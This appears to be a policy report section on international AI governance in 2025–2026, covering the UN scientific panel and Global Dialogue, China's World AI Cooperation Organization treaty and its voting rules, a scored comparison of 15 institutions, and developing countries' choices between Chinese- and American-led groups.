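In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital policy. It called for two new bodies, as the advisory body had recommended, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society to discuss it. The Dialogue first met 22 months after the compact was adopted.

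#### The scientific panel

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are the journalist Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, who had already led the scientific report planned at Bletchley Park.

In their first report, the panel's members found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. They also found that software agents were improving quickly while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. They attributed the divide between countries partly to unequal access to AI and partly to unequal influence over how it develops.

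The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the panel's evidence. This gives them a clearer role than GPAI's experts had, but governments can more easily ignore a report without recommendations.

#### The Geneva Dialogue

El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part. The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions in the six months before it. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

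The meeting adopted no rules. The Assembly had designed it for discussion, not negotiation, and had given it no new money from the regular budget. At the opening session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety and called for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030, but the meeting did not turn these proposals into commitments.

The Dialogue's effects will depend on what governments do next. The co-chairs' summaries feed into consultations among governments that will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, which Oweke expects between October 2027 and August 2028. Member states could then give the Dialogue the power to negotiate, begin work on a treaty or end the UN's AI mandate. For now, the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel's mandate lasts three years.

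The United States took part at working level, although it had sent its commerce secretary to Évian three weeks earlier. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. The EU's representative in Geneva asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

Participants in a private discussion, which Tanner and colleagues summarised without naming the speakers, had mixed views of the meeting. Several were fairly positive, and some saw it as the first real chance for Global South governments to influence global AI policy. Others found the talks abstract and the next steps unclear.

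#### Wording from smaller forums

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the UN's language on AI comes from the OECD or the G7. The Dialogue did not negotiate a declaration, so researchers can compare only its agenda with OECD and G7 texts.

The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" is easy to trace, though. The White House used it for the commitments it obtained from AI companies in July 2023. The G7 included it in its code that October, and the United States put it in the title of its UN resolution the following March. It then became one of the Dialogue's four themes. The phrase did pass through a small forum before reaching a universal one, but the US government was using it at every stage before the Dialogue, so the G7 may have contributed little to its spread.

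Another theme was the gap between countries with AI and those without it. The G7's code includes only a general action on using AI to address global problems. Capacity-building, by contrast, was the subject of China's 2024 resolution and governments' first priority in the consultations. The UN has therefore kept the small forums' language on safety but given much more space to development.

### China's initiative and organisation

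Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, twelve days before the G7 published its code. The initiative is a declaration of principles that emphasises national sovereignty and treats AI as a public good to be developed under the UN. It also opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. The objection to monopolies was presumably about American export controls on chips.

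Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. On 17 June 2026, as the Évian summit ended, Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited all countries to join, according to *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026). The same day, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented WAICO as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide.

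Twenty-nine states, including China, signed the founding agreement on 16 July, and Guterres attended the ceremony, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). None of these 37 states belongs to the OECD.

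China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later the foreign ministry said that the organisation had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). The agreement takes effect only after three ratifications, so China's alone does not legally establish the organisation.

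#### How it would work

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the treaty article by article. The organisation would deal only with civilian AI. It would match countries that need technology with others that can supply it, train people, encourage open-source development, and coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards. A Council of the member states would make decisions, and a Secretariat would carry them out.

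Its rules differ from GPAI's in several ways:

| | GPAI | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Partnership that works through the OECD | Treaty, in force after three ratifications |
| Conditions for joining | Adherence to the OECD Recommendation, a record on responsible AI, competent experts | None beyond being a state |
| Who accepts applicants | All members, by consensus | The Council |
| How it decides | Consensus | Consensus if possible, otherwise a two-thirds vote |
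| Funding | OECD budget, plus €20,000 a year from each non-OECD country | Contributions on an agreed scale, plus gifts that the Council approves |

WAICO is open to every state in principle, but an applicant still needs the Council's approval. It is therefore not quite a universal forum.

China would have no formal veto. The Council can meet only if two-thirds of its members are present, which is 26 out of 38. If all 26 voted, a two-thirds majority of 18 could pass a decision. (Magliveras calculates 13 votes for the original 29 signatories, but a quorum of 20 would need 14 unless somebody abstained.) On paper, this gives China less power to block decisions than the United States has in the OECD. In practice, China would probably have a lot of influence over the staff, budget and projects, because it would host the headquarters and has by far the strongest AI industry of any member.

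The 29 states signed the treaty less than a year after Li proposed the organisation, while GPAI took 24 months to launch. Olson's argument about collective goods helps explain the difference, because China wanted the organisation enough to do most of the work of setting it up. The treaty also seems to place few requirements on how its members regulate AI.

Several people in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised described the organisation as more an exercise in appearances than a set of clear commitments. They also said it had few African participants. The list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) does not really support this, since 10 of the first 29 signatories were African, as were three of the next eight. The criticism about commitments is harder to answer before the organisation has done anything.

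### A study of 15 institutions

The most systematic attempt to place the new organisation is by Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a draft from June, the month before the signing. They compared 15 AI institutions and texts by how they admit members and what they emphasise. For each one, they gave themes such as safety and development a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the scores into an index:

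orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The results for some of the main cases were as follows, with breadth running from 0 for a closed club to 1 for universal membership:

| | Orientation | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | −1.5 | 0.30 |
| OECD principles | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| GPAI | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| UN Dialogue and panel | 0 | 1.00 |
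| UNESCO Recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 |
| China's 2023 initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 |
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing general-purpose AI organisation shares WAICO's combination of universal membership, no test of values and a focus on development. The only other case they place in that category is China's 2023 initiative, which is a declaration, not an organisation.

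The contrast with the G7 and the OECD is large enough to hold despite some disagreement about individual scores. The claim that WAICO is unique depends much more on those scores, because UNESCO's Recommendation also has a positive score and universal membership, and it is only half a point from the Chinese initiative. Changing one judgement by one step could close that gap.

The index is also skewed toward positive scores, because it adds three themes and subtracts two. A text that gave full weight to all five would score +1, the same as UNESCO's text, although it would give development no more weight than rights.

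Guey and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. They chose the 15 cases by hand to represent different blocs, whereas an earlier inventory lists more than 100 institutions. They did not test whether other coders would give the same scores. They also scored WAICO from China's statements about its plans, but several of the others had negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the fifth at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. They declare no competing interests, but coding by people in other countries would make the result more convincing.

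They made three predictions that can now be checked against the July signatures. As they expected, the members are mainly developing countries outside the Western-led bodies, and the treaty sets no political condition for joining. They also expected little overlap with GPAI. Only three of GPAI's 46 countries (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) are on SESEC's list, but GPAI has only eight members outside the OECD and these are three of them, so countries that had a choice between the two were fairly willing to join both.

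### Exclusion or rivalry?

Guey and colleagues describe WAICO as "competitive regime creation", a term from a 2014 article by Julia Morse and Robert Keohane. In such cases, dissatisfied states create a new institution to challenge the rules of an existing one. The term does not explain why China was dissatisfied. Its government may have resented its exclusion from the G7, the OECD and GPAI, or it may have wanted its own organisation because it was competing with the United States.

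The exclusion of most developing countries from the early forums explains fairly well why the UN has new AI bodies. These countries' negotiators chose the UN because every state can take part there.

Exclusion explains China's actions less well. China had already accepted the OECD's principles through the G20 and endorsed the declarations at Bletchley Park and in Paris. Li proposed WAICO only five months after the Paris summit. China also had a full vote at the UN, which was about to create its own AI dialogue. A government that only wanted to be included could have focused entirely on that dialogue.

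China was already a member of the World Bank when it founded a rival, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016. Britain, France, Germany and Italy joined that bank as founding members, whereas no G7 country is among WAICO's known signatories.

China's exclusion from technology is harder to separate from its rivalry with the United States than its exclusion from meetings is. American chip controls keep Chinese companies from buying the best hardware, and a seat at the OECD would not have changed that. The trusted-partner talks at Évian were a useful contrast for Wang Yi when he invited everybody to join the organisation, but China had proposed it nearly a year earlier.

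Most of the other governments that signed are not competing to build frontier AI, so rivalry alone does not explain why they did. Many want training, computing power and cheap models, and China offered to help with these when the G7's texts included little such help. So China would probably have founded some organisation of this kind even if GPAI had admitted it, but fewer countries might have joined if richer ones had done more to help them.

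Exclusion does not automatically push a country towards China. India belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, but it did not sign, unlike Brazil, Russia and South Africa, its partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies. The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests security concerns and India's alignments as possible reasons, and warns that India could lose influence by staying out.

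### Can small forums help universal ones?

Supporters of small groups can also support the UN. Camelli and de Mooij want the UN to lead, but they accept that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards. They object to rules made only by small groups because such rules would reflect the power of a few countries and companies.

Participants at Geneva proposed a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would connect existing initiatives without creating a global regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports the idea. Small coalitions would work on particular problems, such as watermarks, deepfakes or shared computing power, and other countries could then adopt the results. The article accepts that this approach would not bind the United States or China.

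The UN scientific panel is an example of how this can work. Bengio's earlier report began as a plan among 28 countries, and participants in the discussion after Geneva noticed that the panel's report covers many of the same risks.

Costa Rica suggested in Geneva that by 2027 countries should have a minimum of shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways to report incidents. The OECD already has a definition of AI and a framework for classifying incidents, so the UN could save years by starting from them. But governments that went to the UN because they distrust ready-made rules might want to write their own. They would accept the OECD's work more easily if they could change it, but making changes would use up some of the time saved.

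Small forums have less to offer on capacity-building, the subject that governments in Geneva ranked first, because a good testing standard does not give a country computing power or trained engineers. Guterres has pointed to a new network for AI capacity-building and to forthcoming recommendations for a global fund, but both would need contributors to pay for them.

### What African, Latin American and Southeast Asian governments chose

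Schoemaker, of the Geneva Graduate Institute, worries that the choice for poorer countries has become "accept this patron or that one". One option is China's organisation, and another is Pax Silica, an American-led group founded in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals. Ten partners joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. According to Tanner and colleagues, many of its members want reassurance that they will keep access to American models.

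Governments have often avoided an exclusive choice:

| | GPAI | WAICO signatory | Joined Pax Silica in June 2026 | Other choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Yes | No | Yes | Helped draft the Council of Europe convention |
| Brazil | Yes | Yes | No | Has its own AI plan, with Latin American and African partners |
| Costa Rica | Yes | No | Yes | Helped draft the Council of Europe convention |
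| Indonesia | No | Yes | No | Endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts |
| Kazakhstan | No | Yes | Yes | |
| Kenya | No | Yes | No | Founding member of the safety institutes' network |
| Vietnam | No | Yes | No | Member of the Hiroshima Friends Group |

Latin America is the most divided of the three regions. Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua and Venezuela signed China's agreement, while Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined the American-led group. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped write the Council of Europe's convention, a binding treaty led by Western states. Few other developing countries have helped write any AI text.

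Seven of the 11 members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had signed by the end of July: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam. Singapore and Thailand had not, and both were helping to run projects for the Hiroshima Friends Group. ASEAN also has a voluntary guide to AI governance, so its members do not depend entirely on texts from outside the region.

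Thirteen African states signed, about a quarter of the continent's countries. Nigeria and Rwanda are not on SESEC's list. African governments have also tried to bargain together, through the African Union's strategy and the Africa AI Council, which the Smart Africa alliance created in November 2025 to pool resources and negotiate as a single market. The council could draw on a $60 billion Africa AI Fund announced earlier that year, but Schoemaker writes that the fund "remains far more announced than disbursed". Without that money, African states will find it harder to refuse conditions attached to foreign chips or models.
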